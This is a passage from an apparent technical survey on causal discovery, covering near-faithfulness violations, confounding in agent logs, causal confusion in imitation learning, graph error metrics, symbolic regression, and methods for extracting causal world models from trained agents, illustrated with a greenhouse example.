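PC does not need all of these dependences, but counting only the ones it needs lowered the shares only slightly. The shape of the graph matters much more. According to Uhler and colleagues' formulas, at least 9% of ten-variable models fall below the 0.01 threshold if only one route joins each pair of variables. If one cause affects one outcome by eight routes, each through a different intermediate variable, at least 99.99% do, because the routes can offset one another in so many ways. Excluding weak arrows lowered the share a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the second. These figures depend on the distribution used to draw the coefficients, and nobody knows which distribution real systems follow.

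Near-cancellation also limits the guarantees a method can give about its errors. For any particular greenhouse that satisfies faithfulness, PC gets the right answer once the log is long enough, a property called pointwise consistency. A grower would prefer uniform consistency, which means that one log length keeps the error rate low whatever her greenhouse is like. *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (Robins, Scheines and colleagues, 2003) proves that no method can offer this if there may be hidden common causes, even when the time order is known. In the paper's example, smoking raises disease by 0.72 while a hidden common cause contributes 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72, so smoking and disease are uncorrelated. Faithfulness rules out this exact cancellation but allows near-cancellation. For any sample size, there are therefore two systems with different causal effects that no method can tell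 apart using that much data. For the same reason, no valid confidence interval for the effect shrinks as the data grow.

A stronger assumption restores the guarantee. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) assumes that every real dependence exceeds some fixed threshold, but the simulations above suggest that this is often false. The paper also describes a weaker assumption under which the test returns "no conclusion" when the correlations it relies on are small. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) presents a later proposal that also leaves some cases undecided. Marking an arrow "undecided" seems more useful to a reader than leaving it out.

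Agents have an advantage here because they usually know what happened first. Uhler and colleagues point out that if the order of the variables is known and nothing is hidden, one only has to check whether each coefficient is zero. If temperature's direct effect on growth is 0.3, regressing growth on all earlier variables gives 0.3 for temperature and 0.6 for moisture, even though temperature and growth are uncorrelated.

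### Reasons missing from the record

The time order doesn't help if the agent's behaviour policy, the rule by which it chose its actions, depended on something that the log omits. Suppose a worker fertilises the plants more on some days than on others, and the agent sees this and sets the valve to match. Each unit of fertiliser adds 0.5 to growth, but the log doesn't record fertiliser, so the valve's effect is confounded with the fertiliser's. Judging from the log, opening the valve by one notch appears to add 0.98 to growth, when it really adds 0.48. PC would keep a line between the valve and growth, because the valve setting varies with the amount of fertiliser.

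If the agent picks a random setting on half the days, the apparent effect falls to 0.73, so half the error remains. Recording which days were random solves the problem, because those days alone give 0.48. An artificial agent needs very little storage to record this, but people who release logs of agent behaviour would have to plan for it beforehand.

Hidden reasons are especially likely when several agents coordinate. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to accelerate because the car beside it moves, when both cars are reacting to a green light. Ghosh simulated groups of two, three or four agents that open doors in sequence, navigate around one another or negotiate a narrow corridor, and replaced a share of their expert actions with random ones. As that share grew, the recovered graphs came closer to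 the true ones. However, the method assumes that an agent's hidden intent affects what happens next only through the agent's actions. The unrecorded fertiliser breaks that assumption because it feeds the plants directly.

In the narrow corridor, the random actions could also disrupt the cooperation that the model was supposed to observe. Ghosh advises against uniformly random actions outside simulation without a separate safety layer, and suggests targeting the randomness instead.

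### Mistaking what the agent responds to

A person may also want the graph to show what drives the agent's own choices. Such a graph can be wrong even if the record contains everything the agent saw. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that programs that learn by copying an expert can learn the wrong causes of the expert's actions.

The standard example is a car with a brake light on its dashboard. The light comes on when the driver brakes, and drivers usually keep braking for a while, so a lit light predicts braking a moment later very well. A program that copies the driver may learn to brake only when the light is already on. It can predict the recorded actions well and still fail when it has to drive, because the light stays off until the car brakes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats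 the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of the light and the braking, which makes this case similar to the fertiliser example.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train policies for many possible graphs of what the expert attends to, then run some of them in the environment to find out which graph works. They observed the problem in natural settings but tested the remedy only in simpler, synthetic ones. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these tests added the misleading variable by hand. That paper deals with one common case, in which a program that sees the recent past simply repeats the expert's last action. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) changes the starting state to find misleading inputs, then hides them from the learner. It worked on two small control tasks.

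Real robots have the same trouble. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. Each motion appeared more often with one background colour in the training examples, and the researchers tested the robot against a white background. One diagnostic method apparently attributed the robot's failures to the stacked book. Another traced them to examples that combined horizontal pulling with a white background, and rebalancing the training data to correct for this gave a success rate of 84%. That remedy requires some examples that break the correlation. If a cup always stands next to a bowl, as in an example from *CIVIL* (2025), the recorded images can't show whether the robot should look for the cup or the bowl.

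### Unvisited states, blunt actions and changing mechanisms

Even by acting at random, an agent can't learn about a mechanism that never operated while it was recording. Suppose the greenhouse has a safety vent that opens when the air is more than five units above its usual temperature. If the noise is normally distributed, this happens about once in thirteen years, so the vent will probably stay closed for the whole of a thousand-day log. A variable that never changes can't correlate with anything, so the vent gets no arrows, and the graph looks the same as if somebody had tested the vent and found that it did nothing. One remedy is to print the range of conditions in the log beside the graph.

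More random actions widen this range, but only among the states that the agent can reach. Ghosh tested trained models on rearranged layouts and divided their errors by their errors on the original layout. The typical ratio rose from 1.9 for the models trained with the fewest random actions to 5.3 for those trained with the most. The added randomness did not prepare those models for unfamiliar positions. It may not have made their predictions worse in absolute terms, though, since they may have had smaller errors on the original layout.

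Some actions change several variables at once. Suppose a misting command cools the air by one unit and adds one unit of water to the soil. Cooler air also dries the soil less, so moisture rises by 1.5 units in total, and growth rises by 0.5. Someone who assumes misting affects only the soil will calculate that each unit of moisture adds 0.33 to growth, but the true figure is 0.6. A researcher also can't tell from misting whether temperature affects moisture or the reverse, because misting sets both. Zhao and colleagues' condition for orienting an arrow requires an experiment that sets exactly one of the two variables the arrow connects.

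A second action with a different mixture of effects can separate the two influences. Turning up the heater by one notch warms the air by 1, lowers moisture by 0.5 and raises growth by 0.1. If m and t are the direct effects of moisture and temperature on growth, the two actions give

```
misting:   1.5m − t = 0.5
heating:  −0.5m + t = 0.1
```

and the solution is m = 0.6 and t = 0.4. This works only if neither action affects growth in some other way, such as by washing dust off the leaves.

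Mechanisms can also change while the agent is recording. If the water pipe clogs halfway through the year and the valve's effect falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the whole year's data may suggest an effect of about 0.5, which was never true. Merging different periods can also create false lines. Suppose that in winter the agent's heater settings average one notch above their yearly mean and its valve settings one notch below theirs, and that the reverse holds in summer. The two settings are independent within each season but have a correlation of −0.5 over the year (if the seasons are equally long and each setting has a variance of 1 within a season). Zhao and colleagues' proof that an agent can recover separate contexts doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the merged data produce only arrows that exist in some context. Including the season as a variable removes the false line, but only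 if somebody notices that the season matters.

### Counting the mistakes

Researchers can score a recovered graph against the true one with the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the count of added, deleted and reversed arrows that Zheng and colleagues used on the protein data. The SHD treats all arrows as equally important. The structural intervention distance (SID), which Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann proposed, counts wrong predictions about interventions instead. For each ordered pair of variables X and Y, researchers calculate the effect on Y of setting X by adjusting for X's parents in the recovered graph. The SID is the number of pairs for which this calculation can give a wrong answer even with unlimited data.

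The two measures can rank the same graphs in opposite orders. Here are two faulty versions of the original greenhouse graph:

| Recovered graph | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|
| Correct arrows plus H → G and V → G | 2 | 0 |
| H → T reversed, all else correct | 1 | 4 |

The two extra arrows in the first graph do not make the calculations wrong, because with enough data their coefficients come out as zero. The second graph wrongly implies that the heater affects nothing, when it actually affects temperature, moisture and growth, and that changing the air temperature would change the heater setting.

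So the SID suits someone who will calculate with the graph, but it can understate how misleading the graph is to people who will only look at it. A grower who sees the first drawing without its coefficients may believe that the heater and valve affect the plants directly. The SID also doesn't measure the size of an error, so an effect that is off by 0.001 counts as much as one with the wrong sign.

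Predictive accuracy is a poor substitute for either measure. Ghosh pooled 1,240 trained models and found that those with better graphs also predicted better in unfamiliar situations, with a rank correlation of 0.62. The correlation disappeared when he compared only models trained with the same share of random actions. Random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions, and a model with no graph predicted about as well from the same data. Deliberately corrupting the graphs did make the predictions worse, so a very inaccurate graph can still lead to poor predictions.

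### Tests that were too easy

Checking a recovered graph requires knowing the true one, so researchers mostly use simulated data. Often, each simulated variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, with noise of similar size across variables. Variance then tends to build up along the arrows. In a chain where each variable equals the previous one plus noise with variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so sorting the variables by variance reveals their causal order.

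Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald drew attention to this in 2021, in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*. They built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On typical simulated data, it matched algorithms of the same family as NOTEARS, whose least-squares score also depends on the units. When the researchers rescaled every variable to the same variance, those algorithms no longer found the true graph or even its equivalence class. In real data, the variances depend partly on the choice of units. Sorting would fail in the greenhouse example even in the original units, because growth has a lower variance (1.61) than two of its causes, temperature (2) and moisture (2.14).

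Rescaling doesn't make a simulation realistic, so some researchers have turned to physical systems. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built two computer-controlled devices called causal chambers, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel. They know from physics and separate experiments which variables affect which, so they can check a recovered graph against real measurements. Recovering a graph is still easier in the chambers than in most settings where an agent works, because someone has already chosen the variables and can set many of them at will.

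Biology offers larger systems, such as the gene networks in CausalBench, a benchmark by Chevalley and colleagues. It uses measurements of single cells in which experimenters have switched off individual genes. Nobody knows the full graph of influences among the genes, so part of the scoring checks whether switching off one gene changes the activity of the genes its arrows point to in the recovered graph. Methods that used the results of these experiments should have had a large advantage over methods that used only undisturbed cells, but in the first published comparison they generally did no better.

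## Writing the mechanisms as readable equations

Even a correct graph shows only which variables enter each mechanism. The arrows into soil moisture mean that M = f(V, T, U_M) for some function f, and somebody still has to find f. A neural network can approximate almost any f, but a grower can't compare thousands of weights with what she knows about soil. To get an equation she can check, she has to restrict f to a simpler form.

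| Form | Moisture in the greenhouse | What a reader can check | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear coefficients | 0.8V − 0.5T | The sign and size of each effect | Effects that level off or depend on another variable |
| Additive curves | One curve for V plus one for T | Where each effect levels off or reverses | Effects that depend on another variable |
| Small decision tree | "Valve above normal, air cool: 1.2 on average" | Each rule, against the matching days in the log | Gradual change |
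| Formula | 0.8·W·V − 0.5T | How the inputs combine, and what happens at extremes | Anything that needs a very long expression |

A tree that splits the valve and the temperature at their usual levels has four rules, with average moistures of 1.2, 0.07, −0.07 and −1.2. Anyone with the log can check these averages. But the tree predicts that warming the air from −2 to −0.1 doesn't change the soil's moisture, and that warming it from −0.1 to 0.1 dries the soil by 1.13. Trees work better for mechanisms that switch between states, such as an irrigation tank that is either full or empty.

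Additive curves handle gradual change well, but they can't express that the valve works only when the tank holds water (W = 1). They also give the reader plots instead of equations. *EML-CD* (2026) makes this point about CAM, a method that fits such curves, and presents an alternative that learns a formula for each arrow together with the graph.

### Searching for a formula

Ordinary regression starts with a fixed formula and looks for its coefficients. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well. A typical program works as follows:

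1. It generates candidate expressions and stores each one as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and operations such as + or × where branches meet. Most programs then "breed" the better candidates by changing a branch or swapping branches between two of them.
2. It fits the constants in each candidate to the data. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, compared 25 methods and found that most of the top performers had a step like this.
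3. It penalises length, usually by counting the nodes in the tree.
4. It keeps the most accurate formula of each length, which gives a trade-off curve between accuracy and simplicity.

For plant growth in the greenhouse, the curve might look like this:

| Nodes | Formula | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 0.41M | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.51(M + T) | 1.06 |
| 7 | 0.6M + 0.4T | 1.00 |
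| 13 | 0.6M + 0.4T + 0.01MT | Just under 1.00 |

The last formula only fits noise. To decide where to stop, Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues (2026), in *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression*, use a "description length", which should be as small as possible:

```
−log-likelihood + ((k + 1)/2) · ln n − log p(formula)
```

The first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion with its sign reversed, where k now counts the constants in the formula. The last term penalizes unusual or long formulas, and it can be based on the expressions that appear in scientific texts. With 1,000 days of data, the useless MT term improves the log-likelihood by only about 0.5 on average, which is less than the penalty for its extra constant. Going from five nodes to seven improves it by about 30, so the true formula easily scores best. With only thirty days, however, that gain would usually be smaller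 than the penalty. The program would then choose 0.51(M + T), the "climate score" that has no well-defined effect on growth.

The program by Guimerà and colleagues samples many plausible formulas instead of choosing one. It reports the share in which each variable appears, so a reader can see how doubtful an arrow is. They tested it on two simulated variables, one of which affects the other, at four levels of noise. It found the right arrows every time but recovered the exact formula at only one level. At the lowest level the data covered too narrow a range, and at the two highest the noise was too strong for any method to identify the formula. A reader may therefore have good reason to trust that T affects M but little reason to trust the formula for that effect.

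Results on scientific data are mixed. Aldeia and colleagues included twelve small scientific datasets, most with a known law. Only one of the 25 methods recovered one of those laws, which relates a star's brightness to its pulsation period. On other datasets, the methods found formulas that were either longer and more accurate than the accepted law or shorter and less accurate.

### Equations for change over time

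An agent that reads its sensors every hour can look for equations that describe how fast each variable changes. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced a method for this called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) in *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015). Suppose that the soil also drains, so that

```
dM/dt = 0.8V − 0.5T − 0.2M
```

SINDy estimates dM/dt from successive readings and lists candidate terms, such as a constant, V, T, M and all their squares and pairwise products, which makes ten. It fits all ten coefficients at once, sets those with magnitudes below a threshold to zero and refits the rest. It repeats the last two steps until no more terms are removed. Given enough data, a threshold of 0.1 would leave the three true terms.

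This is much faster than searching through trees, but the user has to choose the threshold and the list of terms. A threshold of 0.3 would delete the drainage term. The equation would then predict that soil under an open valve gets wetter forever, when at normal temperature and V = 1 it settles at M = 4. The choice of units also affects which terms are deleted, because recording temperature in units a tenth as large would shrink its coefficient to −0.05, below a threshold of 0.1.

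*Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) adds that the data must include every variable that matters and that the list of candidate terms must be rich enough to express the true function. Otherwise, SINDy may return a polynomial that only approximates it. Suppose that warm air dries the soil by 0.5·tanh(T), which is close to 0.5T when T is small and levels off at 0.5 as T grows. The first two terms of its polynomial expansion give an effect of −0.5T + 0.17T³, which is accurate near T = 0. At T = 2, however, the polynomial gives +0.33, so hot air appears to wet the soil, while the true effect is −0.48. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (2026) warns that short records, infrequent measurements and a narrow range of starting conditions can all lead to wrong equations.

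### Formulas proposed by language models

Unlike a random search, a language model can use what it learned from text about evaporation, such as the fact that warm air dries soil, to propose formulas that make physical sense. In LLM-SR, the model writes each candidate as a short Python function with unspecified constants. An optimiser fits the constants, and the best candidates go back to the model as a basis for new ones. In LaSR, the model describes in words what the successful formulas have in common, and these descriptions guide the search.

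A language model may also have memorized the answer. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 239 problems designed to make this harder. Of these, 111 are known physical laws solved for a different variable, and 128 combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones. The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the first group, and no system exceeded about 28% in any field of the second.

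Many formulas fitted well but were wrong. The table shows LLM-SR's results on the second group with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. A fit counts as close if every prediction on the test data is within 10% of the true value.

| Field | Close fit | Right formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 67% | 8% |
| Biology | 58% | 25% |
| Physics | 34% | 7% |
| Materials science | 88% | 4% |

Newer results depend heavily on the measure. In *L2G-SR* (2026), which requires fits within 1%, LLM-SR succeeds on only 7% of the physics problems and 12.5% of the biology problems. *InsightSR* (2026) reports accuracies from 41% in physics to 92% in materials science, but these probably count close fits rather than correct formulas. It also recovers 95% of a set of well-known physics equations, though memorization may help there. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026), GPT-5 judged whether formulas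 matched, and fewer than 10% did for every method. A stricter judge may explain part of the difference from the 2025 results, which GPT-4o judged.

Agents do better when they can choose their own experiments. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered known physical laws to create *NewtonBench*, a set of 324 tasks in which an agent sets the inputs and observes the outputs. GPT-5 found the right form in 75.9% of them, and in 40.3% of the hardest. Very slight noise cut the accuracy of the smaller GPT-5-mini by 12% to 16% but barely changed its prediction error, so the decline in its formulas was hard to detect from that error. Access to a code interpreter slightly lowered the scores of the stronger models, possibly because they settled too early on a formula that fitted well enough.

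Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, tested three smaller recent models on the same tasks, with software that tracks hypotheses and the evidence for each. The best of them averaged 72.1%, but only 16.7% on the hardest tasks. On *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), where agents investigate simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, the software cut one model's prediction error by a factor of ten, but the score for that model's written explanations fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

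Both LLM-SRBench and NewtonBench ignore the values of constants when they compare formulas. By that standard, G = 0.6M + 0.1T would count as a correct equation for plant growth, even though it leads to bad decisions about the heater.

### Equations that fit and still mislead

A grower who regressed growth on temperature alone would get that 0.1, whereas the structural coefficient is 0.4. The 0.1 is the correct total effect of warming the air, but using it as the temperature coefficient in an equation that already contains moisture counts the drying twice. The resulting model predicts that turning the heater up one notch lowers growth by 0.2 instead of raising it by 0.1. Regressing growth on both of its parents in the graph gives the correct coefficients, 0.6 for moisture and 0.4 for temperature.

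An equation can also run backwards. Solving the moisture equation for temperature gives

```
T = 1.6V − 2M + 2U_M
```

If U_M is small, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a regression of temperature on the valve and moisture explains 98% of the variation in temperature, while the true mechanism, T = H + U_T, explains only 50%. But if somebody waters the soil by hand and raises M by 1, the backward equation predicts that the air will cool by about 2 units, even though temperature doesn't depend on moisture. The first group of problems in LLM-SRBench rewards backward equations like this one, since the benchmark counts a law solved for a different variable as correct whether or not that variable is an effect.

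Guimerà and colleagues had the same problem with a simulated ecosystem. In the simulation, sunlight warms the air, and both affect plant growth and respiration. Their program expressed air temperature as a function of its own past value, plant growth and respiration, and left out sunlight. This formula predicted new data better than the true one because plant growth and respiration depend on temperature and so carry information about its noise.

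They suggest testing whether the errors of a fitted equation are independent of its inputs. The temperature formula failed this test, and the respiration formula, which had the right form, passed. However, as with additive noise models, the test can't detect a backward linear equation if all the noise is normally distributed. Allowing only a variable's parents as inputs prevents this mistake if the graph is right.

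A correct graph doesn't help with extrapolation. The terms −0.5T and −0.5·tanh(T) differ by about 0.004 at T = 0.3 and by about 0.52 at T = 2. If the temperature stays within 0.3 of normal and U_M has a variance of 1, an even chance of telling the two apart would take more than a million daily records. About two weeks at T = 2 would give the same chance, so an agent that can safely run its heater hard for a while should do so.

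Real data produce the same ambiguity. One program that Aldeia and colleagues tested used a tanh to fit Kepler's six data points on planetary orbits almost perfectly. Because a tanh levels off, the formula sets a maximum length for a planet's year, while Kepler's law sets none. In the tests by Shojaee and colleagues, every method made larger errors outside the range of its training data. Methods that found more of the right formulas tended to do better there, which is a good reason to hold back some extreme cases for testing.

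### What the leftover noise means

An equation for a structural causal model also needs a noise term. If the noise is additive, one can recover it for any day by subtracting the prediction from the observation, as in the earlier calculation for Tuesday. This requires the right function, a record of every direct cause and accurate sensors. For example, if 0.2 of Tuesday's moisture reading of 0.5 was sensor error, the recovered U_M would be 0.3 instead of 0.1.

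Errors in the function also end up in the noise. With the incorrect coefficient of 0.1 for temperature, Tuesday's U_G comes out as 0.58 instead of 0.22. If the grower asks how much the plants would have grown on Tuesday with the heater at 0 instead of 1, the correct model gives 0.90, slightly less than the 1.0 she observed. The faulty model gives 1.20, so she would wrongly conclude that the heater reduced growth.

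The noise may also depend on the inputs. If the valve sprays unevenly, the moisture equation might be M = 0.8V − 0.5T + V·U_M. On Tuesday the valve was at 1, so U_M is still 0.3, but at V = 2 the noise would have added 0.6 to moisture. The earlier estimate of Tuesday's growth with the valve at 2 then rises from 1.48 to 1.66. A plot of the errors against the valve setting would reveal this, because their spread would double between V = 1 and V = 2.

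More generally, if moisture always rises with U_M, we can recover each day's rank among days with the same valve setting and temperature. No data can confirm the counterfactual assumption that the day would keep its rank at any other setting.

### Mechanism or summary

Some formulas describe a neural network, which may not match the system it was trained on. KaCGM, a method that *EML-CD* discusses, trains networks on a known graph and then extracts formulas from them. A formula might match such a network to within 0.001 at every temperature from −3 to 3. But if the training data stopped at 0.3, the match above 0.3 is not evidence that the formula is accurate for the soil. Readers need both the formula's error against the network and the network's error against real measurements.

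A short formula can reasonably be said to describe a variable's mechanism if its inputs are the variable's direct causes and it keeps predicting correctly, with the same constants, when somebody sets those inputs to new values. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) tests models in roughly this way, as few benchmarks do, by scoring their forecasts for interventions that were not in the training data. Whether a law can be identified also depends on how the data were collected. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) isolates this effect by keeping one law fixed and changing only how an agent observes it, so that the law can be identified under one method of observation but provably can't under the other.

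Sometimes people want to understand the network itself. If the greenhouse agent's world model wrongly predicts that very hot air wets the soil, a formula that describes the agent should contain that mistake. Replacing it with the true drying effect would describe the greenhouse more accurately but hide why the agent keeps turning up the heater.

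## Extracting a causal model from a trained agent

A researcher has to study the agent itself to find out what it has learned, including its mistakes. She can vary its situation and observe its choices, or examine the network that makes them.

People have long suspected that a competent agent must contain a model of its surroundings. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, proves much less than its title suggests, since a regulator that does the same thing in every state could satisfy it. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves something closer to that title. If an agent keeps making good decisions when somebody intervenes on its environment, one can work out the environment's causal graph from those decisions.

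### Working out probabilities from bets

Suppose a second agent in the greenhouse only makes forecasts. Each evening it bets on whether the soil will be dry (Y = 1) or moist (Y = 0) the next morning, and earns one point for a correct bet. The heater may run overnight (X = 1) or stay off (X = 0). A researcher wants to know how the agent expects the heater to affect the soil.

She tells the agent that a technician will switch the heater on with probability q, which is do(X = 1), and will otherwise water the soil until it is moist, which is do(Y = 0). The soil will then be dry with probability q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), and the agent should bet on "dry" if this is more than one half. The researcher raises q from 0 to 1 and watches for the point where the bet flips. If it flips at q = 0.625, then

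```
P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8
```

Next she does the same with the heater off. The agent bets on "moist" even at q = 1, so mixing in more watering never changes the bet. She therefore mixes do(X = 0) with do(Y = 1), in which the technician dries the soil. The soil is then moist with probability q × P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)). The bet flips at q = 0.714, which implies that P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) is 0.7. The soil is therefore dry with probability 0.3 when the heater is off and 0.8 when it is on. Because these probabilities differ, the graph needs an arrow from X to Y.

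The researcher can use one more flip point to work out how often the heater normally runs. If she mixes an ordinary night with do(Y = 0) and the bet flips at q = 0.833, the soil is dry on 60% of ordinary nights. If X and Y have no hidden common cause, 0.6 = 0.3 + 0.5 × P(X = 1), so the heater runs on 60% of nights. She now has the whole causal Bayesian network for X and Y without having measured either variable or had the agent bet on the heater.

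The same calculation works further back along the graph. Suppose a cold evening (Z = 1) makes the heater more likely to run, and the bets show that the soil is dry with probability 0.7 under do(Z = 1). Then P(X = 1 | do(Z = 1)) is (0.7 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.8. Errors can grow in this calculation, because dividing by 0.5 turns an error of 0.05 in the 0.7 into an error of 0.1 in the 0.8. Checking how each variable responds to every combination of the others could take 80 flip points for five binary variables and about 10 million for twenty.

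### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt's general theorem covers environments with any finite number of variables, each with finitely many values. It makes these assumptions:

- The agent makes the best possible decision after every local intervention on the environment's variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it or raising it by one. The agent must also decide well when some of its usual inputs are hidden.
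- The researcher knows the agent's utility function and the list of variables, which must include every common cause.
- The agent's decision affects its utility but none of the other variables that determine the utility.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.

For almost all environments that meet these conditions, the agent's decisions determine the graph and the probabilities for every ancestor of the utility. "Almost all" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One kind of exception is a variable that changes how much an outcome varies but not its average. An agent that maximises average growth would make the same choices whether or not it knew about such a variable. The theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's utility, so the recovered graph would leave out irrelevant ones, such as the clock on the greenhouse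 wall.

The first assumption is very demanding. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment, and who must judge their risks without any trial and error there. A doctor who could do this after every possible change would have to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. Real doctors can cope with only some changes. Richens and Everitt expect that agents with narrower abilities still reveal part of the graph, but their theorems don't establish which part.

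The researcher in the betting example also told the agent exactly what the technician would do, which rarely happens outside an experiment. The theorem also applies to agents that cope without being told, because they could cope when told by ignoring the information. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent could plan without being told. It represents possible changes as interventions on a causal model, and the agent tracks the probability of each combination of change and current state.

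Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions after any intervention and for any utility that depends on the modelled variables. Small errors in the model cause proportionally small regret, which is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best possible policy.

### How regret hides weak arrows

Real agents make mistakes, so their bets may not flip exactly where an optimal agent's would. Suppose the forecaster's expected score can be up to 0.1 points below the best possible. When the technician may run the heater, betting on "dry" earns 0.8q points on average and betting on "moist" earns 1 − 0.8q. These differ by at most 0.1 when q is between 0.5625 and 0.6875, so the agent's bet may flip anywhere in that range. A researcher who observes a flip at 0.625 can conclude only that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is between 0.72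 and 0.88.

With the heater off, the same reasoning gives a range of 0.23 to 0.37. The two ranges don't overlap, so the researcher can still draw the arrow from the heater to the soil. But if the soil were dry with probability 0.7 when the heater was off, she would get a range of 0.63 to 0.77, which overlaps the range with the heater on. The difference could then be due to the agent's mistakes, so she would have to leave the arrow out.

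Richens and Everitt prove that this rule never adds a false arrow and omits only arrows for weak effects. They also prove that when regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it. A missing arrow may therefore mean only that the effect was too weak to detect.

To test the method, Richens and Everitt generated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden binary variables joined by an arrow that could point either way. They simulated agents that chose at random between two decisions whenever the worse one stayed within the regret limit. When that limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention, the method found the right graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing the arrow's direction. The test was fairly easy because there were only two variables and the utility function was known. The researchers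 also calculated the agents' policies instead of training any agents.

The theorem doesn't cover the agent that runs the greenhouse, because its valve settings change the soil. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for agents whose actions affect their environment. Their algorithm uses the agent's optimal policies and can also use causal knowledge the researcher already has. They demonstrate it in single-agent and multi-agent environments.

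### Agents that can pursue many goals

Another approach changes the agent's goal and leaves the environment alone. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an agent can achieve enough of the goals it is given, including goals that take many steps, its choices reveal how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

Suppose the soil is either wet or dry each hour, and opening the valve on dry soil makes it wet an hour later with probability 0.8. A researcher who wants to learn this probability from the agent gives it a goal with two ways to succeed:

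- press button A, then open the valve on dry soil ten times, with the soil turning wet at most k times;
- press button B, then open the valve on dry soil ten times, with the soil turning wet more than k times.

The agent can't control how often the soil turns wet, so it should press the button for the more likely result. In ten tries, the probability of at most 7 successes is 0.32, and the probability of at most 8 is 0.62. A competent agent therefore presses B when k is 7 and A when k is 8. The researcher estimates the probability of success as (8 − ½)/10 = 0.75. With fifty tries, the agent would switch at k = 40, and the estimate would be 0.79. She only needs to see which button the agent presses, so the agent doesn't have to carry out the rest of the plan.

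Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state gives the transition function, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The error in each probability P is at most

```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal the agent can handle. Ten tries take 21 steps, because each try counts as two and pressing the button counts as one. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent, so δ = 0.1 means it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. An agent with δ = 0.9 would have to handle goals of about 900 steps for the same guarantee.

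The guarantee is weak for rare events. If a pipe bursts with probability 0.01, the error bound with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.015, so the extracted model may not show that the pipe can burst. The proof also requires that the number of states is finite, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that the probabilities don't change over time. Five greenhouse variables with ten levels each would make 100,000 states.

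An agent that plans only one step ahead may reveal nothing about these probabilities. If it tries to wet the soil by opening the valve rather than running the sprinkler, the valve might work 90% of the time and the sprinkler 80%, or the valve might work 20% of the time and the sprinkler 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices on one-step goals set no limits on any transition probability.

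The researchers tested the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained each agent on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The table gives the average error in the probabilities extracted using goals of different lengths.

| Goal length setting | 500 training steps | 3,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
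| 10 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates, but the method still worked well for the agents with more training. Using goals longer than 50 hardly helped, probably because the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. With 10,000 steps, an agent sees each combination of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03.

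These agents had an explicit model of the environment and used it to plan. The extraction method had no access to that model, so recovering it is good evidence that the method works. But the experiment doesn't test the theorem's more surprising claim that agents built without a model must also contain one.

### Why a transition function is not a causal graph

A transition function gives the likely results of each action, but it treats the whole state as a single item. Suppose each state of a greenhouse consists of a temperature and a soil moisture level, and each step is a day. The transition function may show that turning up the heater tends to produce a hot, dry evening. It doesn't show whether the warm air dried the soil or the dry soil let the air warm up, because either causal direction can produce the same probabilities.

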